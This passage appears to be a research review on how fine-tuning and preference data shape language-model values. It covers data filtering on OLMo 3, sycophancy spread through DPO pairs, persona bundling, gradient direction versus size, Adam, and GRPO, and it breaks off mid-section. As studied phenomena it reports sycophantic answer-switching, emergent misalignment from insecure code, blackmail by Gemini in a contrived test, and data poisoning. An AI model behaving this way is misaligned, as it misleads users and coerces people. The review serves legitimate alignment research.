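The opposing view holds that no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible for a model's values. It combines two independent claims. The first is that most examples teach the same broad traits. For example, an answer about a coding bug and an answer about grief both come from a polite, thorough assistant, so each makes the model slightly more polite and thorough. The second is that fine-tuning teaches the model very little, because it only brings out traits the model already had. If either claim is true, deleting the examples that look most responsible for a trait should have about the same effect as deleting random ones.

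### Filtering that did no better than chance

Rosser and Lee tested this prediction in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. They used OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They started from a version that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a further 100 billion tokens with a heavy share of maths, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. To imitate OLMo's supervised fine-tuning with less compute, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter (the rank sets the size of LoRA's added matrices) on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample that kept the proportions of the full dataset.

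They picked seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the starting model:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

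For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They then ranked all the training documents by their likely contribution to the behaviour, using four kinds of method. EK-FAC gave influence scores. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, detected signs of the behaviour in each document. A related method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations on a document in the same direction as on questions that elicit the behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash read and rated every document. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of documents, and later the top 25%, then retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of documents at random.

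Targeted removal generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal. The probe seemed to succeed on ethical frameworks, but the model trained after its removals had barely become an assistant and scored like the starting model on every other behaviour. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed documents in growing amounts. The curves for Gemini's choices and random choices fell together, and Gemini's choices never did better. Faulty rankings don't fully explain these results, because several of the same methods worked on a test bed where the harmful documents were known.

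The most surprising case is "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the documents (roughly 50) use the word "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing Gemini's top 10%, or 2,500 documents, did not make the model say the phrase any less. But Gemini was told to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signals, such as deference to the user, so it may have missed some of the 50. Using a keyword search to delete every document that contains the phrase would be a cleaner test of whether those documents matter.

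Rosser and Lee tested bold text without using a ranking. They removed the asterisks that mark bold type from the training data and trained again, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. If this result holds up, a signal in the visible formatting can't easily explain it, because that formatting was gone. However, one reader who quickly tried to repeat the test reported that removing bold from the right documents did help reduce bold text in the answers, so the test is worth replicating properly.

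A model trained only on coding problems still picked up the liberal lean and the both-sides habit, among other traits, and so did one trained only on reasoning and science problems. The increases in bold text and validation of feelings were smaller in these models, and refusal did not increase.

Refusal was also the one behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. When Rosser and Lee added the quarter of documents that the probe or Gemini rated highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal came back and rose above the level of a model trained on everything except the top 10%. This is good evidence that those documents teach refusal. But a quarter of the dataset is more than 6,000 documents, so even for refusal, the result doesn't show that a handful of examples is responsible.

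### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

The OLMo 3 experiments covered supervised fine-tuning. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the preference training that comes after it. They asked a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They measured sycophancy as how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 challenges. For OLMo 3 the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after preference training with DPO, and 33% after later reinforcement learning.

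If anything, the visible content of the preference data favored answers that were not sycophantic. Of about 260,000 pairs, 4% involve more than one exchange. The user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and the assistant doesn't give in to a false claim in any of them. Blank and colleagues also had a language model rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's opinion. About 6% of preferred answers endorsed it, as did a slightly higher share of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

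The cause seems to be the models that wrote the answers. For 125,000 pairs, OLMo's developers took every preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. (This is called delta learning, because the model learns from the difference between a stronger and a weaker writer.) If one model C writes all the preferred answers and another model R writes all the rejected ones, the score that best separates them is

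ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Training therefore pushes the student towards whatever C does more often than R, including things that never come up in the pairs. Qwen3-32B gives way about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B under the same challenges. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of writers, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, sycophancy fell to 0.6%.

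They then tried to find a responsible subset. Goodfire's probe-based attribution method, which had removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour by filtering 30,000 pairs, had little effect on sycophancy even after filtering 60,000. A second method scored each pair by how strongly an instruction to yield to social pressure would shift a model's preference between the two answers. With OLMo's own training settings, students trained on the top 25,000 pairs were no more sycophantic than students trained on a random 25,000. With more aggressive settings the difference was under three points. Sycophancy did, however, grow steadily with the number of randomly chosen delta-learning pairs:

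| Random pairs used in DPO | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A small random sample of the pairs has almost no effect, and 75,000 pairs have about the same effect as the full dataset. This is what one would expect if every pair contributed a little. Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could delete over 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy.

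All 75,000 pairs behind that figure came from the delta-learning half. In the other half, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models, and training on that half alone gave a rate of 21%. The signal is spread across individual pairs but is stronger in some sources than others, so a developer could still reduce it by changing which models write the answers. The source of the answers also mattered for Tülu 3, another open model. Its original preference data slightly lowered sycophancy, while delta-learning answers to the same prompts more than doubled it.

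The label-swapped model was also less firm than the 0.6% suggests. It gave way 82% of the time when the challenge named a specific wrong answer, such as "the answer is B". OLMo 3 gave way to such challenges about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The trait spread across the preference data was therefore a tendency to abandon correct answers under vague pressure, which is narrower than sycophancy in general.

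### Traits that come as a bundle

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most developed explanation of why training on code would make a model lean liberal. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it has to represent what each of them would say. Fine-tuning then narrows down what one character, the Assistant, is like, and the model treats that character as the author of its replies. Each training example counts as evidence about the Assistant, so the model becomes more like whoever would plausibly give that answer to that prompt, and takes on their other traits too.

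One can write this down by treating training as if it were Bayesian updating, though real training only resembles it loosely:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(answer₁ | prompt₁, character) × P(answer₂ | prompt₂, character) × …

Suppose a helpful professional is, on average, 1% more likely than a careless stranger to have written each of 1,000 answers. One answer is very weak evidence, but together they multiply the odds that the professional wrote them by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. If a filter removes the 100 answers that give the strongest evidence, and each of those gave three times the average, the remaining answers still multiply the odds by about e⁷, or 1,100. The model would still learn the same character, with all its traits, and the filter would appear to have failed even though it had correctly removed the strongest examples.

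This account fits emergent misalignment well. Someone who slips security holes into code without saying so is more likely to be malicious in other ways, whereas someone who writes the same code on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad data thus seems to have strengthened a feature the model had already learned in pretraining.

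*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on stories in which different types of character are told not to do something. One type responds by mentioning bees and a rival type by mentioning crows, so the researchers could trace whose habits the Assistant picked up. Polite, helpful characters influenced it most, but sarcastic characters had more influence when a system prompt made the Assistant sarcastic. How much an example affects a model therefore depends partly on who seems to be speaking, which gradient size does not measure.

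*Open Character Training* (2025) reports that training a model towards a list of desired traits also suppressed the opposite traits, which were not on the list. The training also made different models' preferences among traits more alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. The suppression is weaker evidence for bundling, since becoming kinder more or less entails becoming less cruel. Coding data that makes a model more liberal is better evidence, because coding has no logical connection to being liberal.

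Bundling has limits, though, since refusal did not come with the rest of the bundle when Rosser and Lee trained on code. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain an assistant's behaviour. They also warn that interpretability tools may detect representations left over from pretraining more easily than newly learned ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

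### What deletion can miss

If filtering the training data fails to remove a trait, that is weaker evidence that values are spread across the data than it seems. The trait may come entirely from a group of redundant examples, and enough of them can survive even a large deletion to teach it in full. Removing the top-ranked examples then does no better than removing random ones, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the trait had no identifiable source.

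The sycophancy experiment has the same problem. Even if all 60,000 filtered pairs had come from the delta-learning half, 65,000 pairs from that half would have remained, and judging by the table, a random 65,000 would produce a rate of about 30%. The filter's failure rules out a small, irreplaceable core of sycophantic pairs, but it couldn't have shown much else. The comparison between the top 25,000 and a random 25,000 is more informative because no copies remain to replace the missing pairs.

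Deleting examples does reduce a behaviour when its cause is concentrated in a subset of them. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to reinforce a nonsense trigger word in a small model by giving a bonus to some of the rollouts that contained it. Leaving out the rollouts that got the bonus cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points across three runs, while leaving out the same number of random rollouts made no difference.

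Researchers can get around redundancy by replacing answers instead of deleting them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) does this for two odd habits of Gemini: doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. The model showed both habits when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but not when it trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other models.

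They then varied the answers to small groups of prompts. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to make the model doubt the date. The reverse removed the doubt. But dropping the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest changed almost nothing. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

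So 5–7% of the data could switch a trait on or off in this experiment, even though deleting those examples would have suggested that they hardly mattered. A failed filter is therefore poor evidence that a value has no local source. The result doesn't fully establish that values do have local sources, because an OLMo answer isn't a neutral replacement. It shows the model how to handle dates without doubting them, which may overpower faint hints in the other 9,266 answers. When the researchers mixed in Gemini's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with their share, which fits a signal spread through the data. Blackmail increased with fewer of Gemini's answers, and using them on just 89 prompts about harmful requests was enough.

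Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, made the comparison more systematic. They used EK-FAC to pick 2.5% of a fine-tuning set, then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers. They mainly targeted abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting and reweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, while rewriting reliably increased or decreased abstention. They repeated the experiment on refusal with the larger OLMo 2 model. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

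| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples ranked as most helpful for refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Rewriting the chosen examples did about twice as much damage as rewriting random ones, so the influence scores did distinguish the chosen examples from random ones in a way that deletion did not reveal. But rewriting random examples also did far more damage than deleting the chosen ones. Much of the effect therefore comes from adding contrary lessons, and is weak evidence about which of the original answers taught the model to refuse. Deletion also failed here for refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. They removed at least four times as large a share of the data, which may explain the difference.

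Whole examples may also be the wrong unit to remove. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no visible connection to it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering individual tokens by their EK-FAC scores removed a significant part of the effect, while filtering entire examples worked less well. A signal can therefore be spread over many examples and still depend on particular tokens within them.

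### Taught thinly, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their result. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through a faint signal in nearly all the data, or the starting model may already contain assistant characters with these behaviours, which fine-tuning only elicits. If the starting model could be made to act like an assistant, it should show the behaviours under the second explanation but not under the first.

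This is hard to test because the starting model often goes off task, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable assistant replies. Rosser and Lee tried two separate adjustments: starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," and counting only the usable replies. For some behaviours, these adjustments closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model. A sizeable gap remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weak after training on code alone.

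In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off a fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the starting model continue from there. Most of the behaviours were generic chatbot habits that the starting model shared. The exceptions were refusal and validation of feelings, which Rosser and Lee believe fine-tuning taught. Filtering reduced refusal but not validation, so validation is the best candidate among the seven behaviours for one learned from small contributions across the data.

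The behaviours may have been "already there" only because similar examples had taught them to the model earlier. OLMo's mid-training included Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers that its developers later reused in the fine-tuning data. Filtering the fine-tuning data does not remove those earlier copies, so Rosser and Lee repeated parts of the study on a version without mid-training. This version needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially for validation of feelings, and narrow training data brought out less of the full set of behaviours. Both changes suggest that mid-training explains part of the original result. But the models with lower scores were often worse assistants in general, so some of the improvement may not be specific to the behaviour.

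Other work is evidence against the view that fine-tuning always just elicits existing traits. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model fixed and raised or lowered sycophancy by changing who wrote the answers. Google DeepMind did much the same with blackmail and date confusion. In that study a third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on who wrote the answers, so the three traits don't seem to belong to one bundle. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning aligns a model's stances with the values in its instruction data, and that preference training on widely used datasets then changes those stances very little, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. The stances did change when the preference data was deliberately built with a wide gap in values between the two answers.

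Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* also suggests that supervised fine-tuning is important. Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored similarly to the finished models on a range of safety tests. But the paper did not test models with pretraining alone, so it can't show how much each of those two stages contributed.

The OLMo 3 study's small scale may also favour the second explanation. Its fine-tuned model gave usable replies only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version. Much of the training's effect was therefore on whether the model acted as an assistant at all, which almost any documents can teach. This would also explain why the two curves for the both-sides habit fell together, since removing data of any kind leaves a worse assistant. Training a small adapter on 1% of the data may mostly select among behaviours the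 model already has, whereas full fine-tuning on the whole dataset has more capacity to teach new ones.

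## The case that a gradient's direction matters more than its size

A third view is that the direction of the gradients matters most. A large gradient mostly means that the model gave an answer a low probability. Whether training on that answer changes a value depends on whether its gradient points in a direction that affects that value, and on whether other examples' gradients reinforce it or cancel it out.

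### What a few large gradients add up to

A small training step changes a behaviour in proportion to ‖a‖ × ‖b‖ × cos(a, b), the dot product of the example's gradient a and the behaviour's gradient b. Since b is the same for every example, examples differ only in their norm ‖a‖ and their cosine with b. In a model with a billion weights, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.00003. At that cosine, a gradient of norm 100 affects the behaviour less than a gradient of norm 1 with a cosine of 0.01. Real gradients have more in common than random directions do, but a large gradient still has little effect on the behaviour if its cosine with b is close enough to zero.

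Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 examples, of which 990 have gradients of norm 1 and ten have gradients of norm 10. The ten are 1% of the examples, but they account for about 9% of the summed norm (100 of 1,090) and about half of the summed squared norm (1,000 of 1,990).

Suppose each of the 990 ordinary examples has a gradient component of 0.3 in a shared direction, say towards politeness, and the rest of each gradient points in an unrelated direction. Along the shared direction, they add up to 990 × 0.3 = 297. If the ten large gradients are unrelated to each other, they mostly cancel, and their total is about 10 × √10, or 32. The ordinary examples therefore have more than nine times the effect of the outliers, even though the outliers account for half of the squared norm.

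The squared norm is misleading here because it leaves out agreement between examples. The squared length of a sum of gradients is

‖Σ gᵢ‖² = Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ gᵢ · gⱼ (over all pairs with i ≠ j)

The first term is the 1,990 from before. The second term measures how much the examples agree, and the 990 ordinary ones contribute about 88,000 to it. The sizes alone account for about 2% of the total.

The picture changes if the ten large gradients all point the same way, because their total is then 100 instead of 32.

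| Direction of the ten large gradients | Their total | Total of all 1,000 along the shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to anything | 32 | about 297 |
| All along the shared direction | 100 | 397 |
| All against it | 100 | 197 |
| All in one new direction, at right angles to it | 100 | 297 |

In the second row, 1% of the examples supply a quarter of the movement. In the third, they cancel a third of the movement produced by the others. The last row is the most worrying for specific values. The ten examples hardly affect the shared direction, but if a value such as honesty lies along the new direction, they determine it almost alone.

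The example depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. With a shared component of 0.03, the ordinary examples would add up to only 30, and even unrelated outliers would match that total. The gradients in the example are also fixed, whereas in real training they shrink as the model learns.

### Why attribution methods divide out the norm

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) used influence functions to find the training examples that most influenced each prediction of an image classifier. They kept getting outliers and mislabelled images, and often the same ones. The five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images included only 4,869 different images in total. The model gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.511.

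Their solution was to divide each influence score by the distance that extra weight on the example would move the model:

relative influence = influence of z on f / ‖H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)‖

This method ranks examples by how much they affect one prediction for a given amount of change to the whole model. It replaces a dot product with a cosine. The combined list grew to about 26,430 images, with an average probability of 0.928.

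Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed that standard influence scores can also miss examples that are responsible for a behaviour. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the 150 images classified handwritten digits roughly at random, while those trained with them classified every zero in the test set as an airplane, so the added images must have been responsible. Yet no standard method consistently placed them among the five most influential examples for a zero.

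The networks had learned the zeros so well that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs. Low loss means a small gradient, which in turn means a low score. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It is especially severe for groups of similar examples, because each one helps reduce the loss on the others. A small gradient at the end of training may therefore mean that the example has already influenced the model.

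Their remedy, renormalised influence, rescales every gradient to length 1. Applied to TracIn, this amounts to averaging the cosine between two examples' gradients over the saved checkpoints. On the zeros, it improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times. For ordinary images, they removed the top-ranked training examples for a test image and retrained. Removing the examples chosen by the renormalised ranking hurt the prediction at least as much as removing those chosen by the original ranking, whatever share of the data they removed.

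These experiments tested ways to rank image classifiers' examples after training, so they don't show that gradient size was unimportant while the networks were learning. In fact, methods that used several checkpoints did better than those that used only the final weights, partly because they included checkpoints where the loss on the zeros was still high.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

If direction explains how values spread, the gradients of narrowly bad training data should resemble those of the broader bad behaviour that follows. Reddy and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment. They used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly misaligned answers. Then they measured how similar the gradients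 of those answers were to those of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones.

They report the results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example has a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen secure one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Qwen's AUC was 0.604 and Mistral's was 0.865.

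Two further comparisons help explain this large gap. Reddy and colleagues repeated the test on the models as they were before the insecure-code training, and swapped the two fine-tuned models' harmful answers.

| Model used to compute the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

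Mistral does almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own, so its high score doesn't come from having unusually easy answers to match. Fine-tuning seems to have created a strong link between insecure code and harmful answers in Mistral's gradients, but only a weak one in Qwen's. When Qwen's gradients are tested with Mistral's answers, secure code even comes out as more similar to the harmful answers than insecure code does in three-quarters of pairs. That would be strange if Qwen's gradients represented harmfulness in general. The Qwen model is a coding specialist, so its gradients on code may mostly reflect programming details, but this is a guess. The models also differ in size and in who fine-tuned them.

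The Mistral result is good evidence that a connection between two very different kinds of text can show up in gradients, but weaker evidence that direction caused the misalignment. The connection was largely absent before fine-tuning, so nobody could have used it to predict what the insecure code would do. The test also doesn't show that the insecure examples with the highest scores did the most harm.

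Gradient size could also have contributed, because Reddy and colleagues' basic similarity formula is a dot product, which depends on size as well as direction. Ranking examples by gradient size alone would be a useful check, since Nautiyal found that in reinforcement learning this often did as well as methods aimed at the behaviour.

### Similar form, different content

Gradient similarity may also pick up the form of an answer instead of its content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cites several earlier findings that suggest this. In one study, a search for the training data behind a model's statements of confidence mostly found phrases that sound certain. In another, plain word matching was competitive with gradients at tracing facts to training data. The harmless lists and maths questions that He and colleagues found to damage safety could be another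 example, since they resemble harmful instructions more in layout than in meaning.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) makes the related criticism that rankings based on the whole gradient are sensitive to an example's wording. It proposes using only layers that give consistent results when the prompt is reworded, and combining their ranking with one based on meaning.

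Reddy and colleagues closely matched the secure and insecure code, which protects their experiment from the crudest version of this problem. But the matching doesn't control the style of the harmful answers, which could be one reason swapping those answers reversed Qwen's result. For values, the difficulty is that form and content often go together. A flattering answer has a flattering tone, and a refusal usually opens with an apology.

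### How Adam changes the sizes

So far, this has treated the gradient as if it were the change to the weights. That is roughly true of SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the plain method that subtracts a multiple of the gradient. Most developers use Adam or its close variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for every weight:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g
v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²
change to the weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

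Here g is the batch's gradient for that weight, m is a running average of g, v is a running average of g², and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants β₁ and β₂, commonly 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change.

Suppose the gradients for one weight are normally about 1 in size, so √v is also about 1. An ordinary gradient adds 0.1 to m and moves the weight by about 0.1η at that step. A sudden gradient of 100 adds 10 to m, but it also raises v to about 11, so it moves the weight by about 3η. The gradient is 100 times larger than usual, but its effect at that step is only about 30 times larger. However large the gradient, this effect can't exceed 0.1η/√0.001, or about 3.2η. The large v also takes hundreds of steps to fade, and until it does, later examples have less effect on that weight.

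Adam also changes the gradient's direction, because it divides each weight's gradient by the usual size of that weight's gradients. A gradient of 10 on a weight where 10 is normal becomes 1, while a gradient of 0.1 on a weight where 0.01 is normal becomes 10. The second gradient therefore produces the larger update, although its raw norm is smaller.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of what each example contributed when the same network was trained with SGD and with Adam. The estimates came from training on many random subsets of the same data with each optimizer. The SGD and Adam estimates had a correlation of only 0.058. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since estimates from random subsets vary a good deal. Comparing two sets of Adam estimates would show how much.

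Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, provide firmer evidence. They left single examples out of single training steps, continued training, and compared the real effects with predictions. For a Llama model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on Alpaca at a very low learning rate, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.330 for a method that assumed SGD and 0.665 for their AdamW version. At the highest learning rate they tried, the correlations were only 0.156 and 0.276, so using the right optimiser improves the predictions, but they are still weak when each step is large.

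According to *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for data attribution, a growing family of methods scores the update that an example produces under Adam instead of its raw gradient. This requires the values of m and v from when the model trained on the example, so researchers have to compute the scores during training. The update doesn't capture the example's full effect, because m and v also carry its gradient into later steps. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) compared pairs of training runs that differed in a single gradient. It shows that the gradient's effect on the loss can peak some steps afterwards, and that this effect depends jointly on the gradient's direction, the state of the optimiser and how sensitive the loss later becomes.

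Other optimisers discard even more of the gradient's size. Lion, for example, mixes the new gradient with a running average of past ones, then uses only the sign of each entry. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (*OptiSelect*, 2026) prove that when the running average dominates, the sign rarely depends on the new example, so most examples look nearly equally useful. Yu and colleagues prove that such sign-based methods converge under heavy-tailed noise, and cite a result showing that Adam can converge poorly under the same conditions.

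None of this fully removes an outlier's influence, because the optimiser rescales the batch's average gradient, not each example's. An example that dominates its batch still largely determines the step's direction. Adam mainly limits the step's size relative to other steps.

### Large gradients as a sign of poor data

In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the best training data produced smaller gradients than the worst, whereas one might expect larger ones if large gradients taught the most important lessons. They scored a public set of instructions and answers with four automatic measures of quality, and for each measure compared the 200 best and 200 worst examples on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. In each attention layer, they measured the gradient's size and its effective rank, roughly the number of directions it is spread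 over.

On all four measures, the better examples had smaller gradients spread over more directions. When a model trained to predict human preferences scored the examples, the average gradient size in one type of attention matrix was 2.3 for the best examples and 6.5 for the worst. The effective rank, which measures how many directions a gradient is spread over, was 167 for the best and 41 for the worst. A developer who kept the examples with the largest gradients would therefore have kept much of the worst data.

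However, gradient size only identifies fairly bad data. In Magpie, a dataset already cleaned by its developers, the 200 best and 200 worst examples had gradients of similar size, though their effective rank still differed. Example length may also explain part of the pattern. Short answers tend to have larger average gradients, and a gradient matrix can't have a higher rank than the number of tokens that produced it, so a longer example could look better on both measures regardless of its content.

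In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared four simple predictors of how useful an example is for fine-tuning. The most reliable was the length of the answer relative to the prompt, which did better than a measure of how closely the answer matched the prompt in meaning. This gives some reason to take the case for direction seriously, but the link to gradients is indirect because they didn't test gradient norms. They also used one random seed per run.

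"Quality" in both papers means usefulness for following instructions. A well-written, flattering answer could score highly and still teach a bad value.

### When training contradicts a confident model

Some large gradients do seem to matter a great deal. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied why supervised fine-tuning on one subject often makes a model worse at others. They distinguished two reasons a model might give the correct token a low probability. It may be unsure, with its probability spread over many tokens, or it may be confident in a different token, which they call a confident conflict. In their example, a model expects the word "ball" and has to learn "truncated icosahedron".

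The size of the gradient on the output scores does little to distinguish a confident conflict from uncertainty. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. If a single rival has the other 0.99, the gradient has a length of 1.40. If 99 rivals have 0.01 each, the length is 0.99. The two gradients differ mainly in direction, since the first pushes one rival's score down sharply while the second pushes many rivals' scores down slightly.

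Diao and colleagues first ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability). This nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. They then tried a gentler version that weights each token by its entropy. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths, including those for an older method that weights tokens by their probability.

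| Training | Average maths score | Average score on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Weighted by probability | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| Weighted by entropy | 69.3 | 80.1 |

Weighting by probability shrinks nearly all the large gradients, and the model got worse at maths. Weighting by entropy mainly shrinks those that contradict a confident prediction and keeps those that can teach the model something new. Entropy weighting had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in a 9-billion-parameter model from another family, which lost 3.9 points on the general tests instead of 6.0.

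This result partly supports the view that a minority of the data has most of the influence on what a model learns, since a limited set of tokens with large gradients caused most of the damage. But gradient size alone would not have identified those tokens. The tests covered knowledge, instruction following and language understanding, so we don't know whether the same holds for values. Training a model on an answer that begins "Sure" when it confidently predicts a refusal would create much the same conflict.

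### When large gradients agree

Dividing out the norm can understate the influence of large gradients. Suppose one example's gradient has a norm of 0.001 and a cosine of 0.9 with the behaviour's gradient, and another's has a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.1. Cosine similarity ranks the first example higher, but the second moves the behaviour about 1,100 times as far. Hammoudeh and Lowd themselves stress that large gradients have large effects on a model, and object only to scores that depend almost entirely on gradient size.

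Barshan and colleagues removed the single most influential training example for each of 100 test images of handwritten digits, and retrained a simple classifier each time. Removing the examples picked by plain influence changed the weights about ten times as much as removing those picked by relative influence, so the outliers in the first group were moving the model. Relative influence left them out because it was meant to find examples that would make sense to a user as an explanation, rather than those that changed the model most.

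Size therefore matters most when the large gradients point the same way. This sometimes happens because annotators make the same labelling mistake repeatedly, so every mislabelled pair pushes the model in the same wrong direction. In the earlier preference-training example, 18 such pairs were enough to balance 982 correct ones. Steele's contested examples also had larger gradients than the clean ones, and those gradients mostly pointed the same way. In contrast, the blue-sky images that Rosenfeld and Risteski studied produced two groups of large gradients that pointed in opposite directions.

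*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that an example whose gradient has an unremarkable norm can still do serious damage if the gradient points directly against the model's general knowledge. A search for unusually large gradients would miss such an example.

The third view is right that a large norm doesn't show that an example shaped a value, but a few examples could still account for most of the shaping. Each example's contribution to a value is its norm times its cosine, and these products could be heavy-tailed even if the norms are not, for instance if only a few examples have any bearing on honesty. A test of this would add up each example's products for one value over a whole training run, using the updates the optimiser actually made, and then retrain the model without the examples with the largest totals.

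## Which tokens and rollouts drive reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, which makes it harder to tell which examples shaped it. A rollout's gradient depends on how surprising its tokens were and on how the grader scored it. Most of the detailed measurements come from GRPO, so this section follows one GRPO update from start to finish.

### From rewards to an update

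GRPO compares the rewards of a group of rollouts for the same prompt, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calculates the advantage of each rollout i:

A_i = (reward of i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which makes those tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

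Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct. Its advantage is about 2.47, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.35. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are about 0.94 and −0.94. A rare success therefore gets 2.6 times as much weight as a success in an evenly split group, and seven times as much as each failure beside it. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing. (Some versions of GRPO add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can still produce a gradient.)

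Generating rollouts takes time, so developers often make several updates before generating new ones. After the first update, the model no longer matches the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token:

ρ = probability of the token under the current model / its probability when the model generated it

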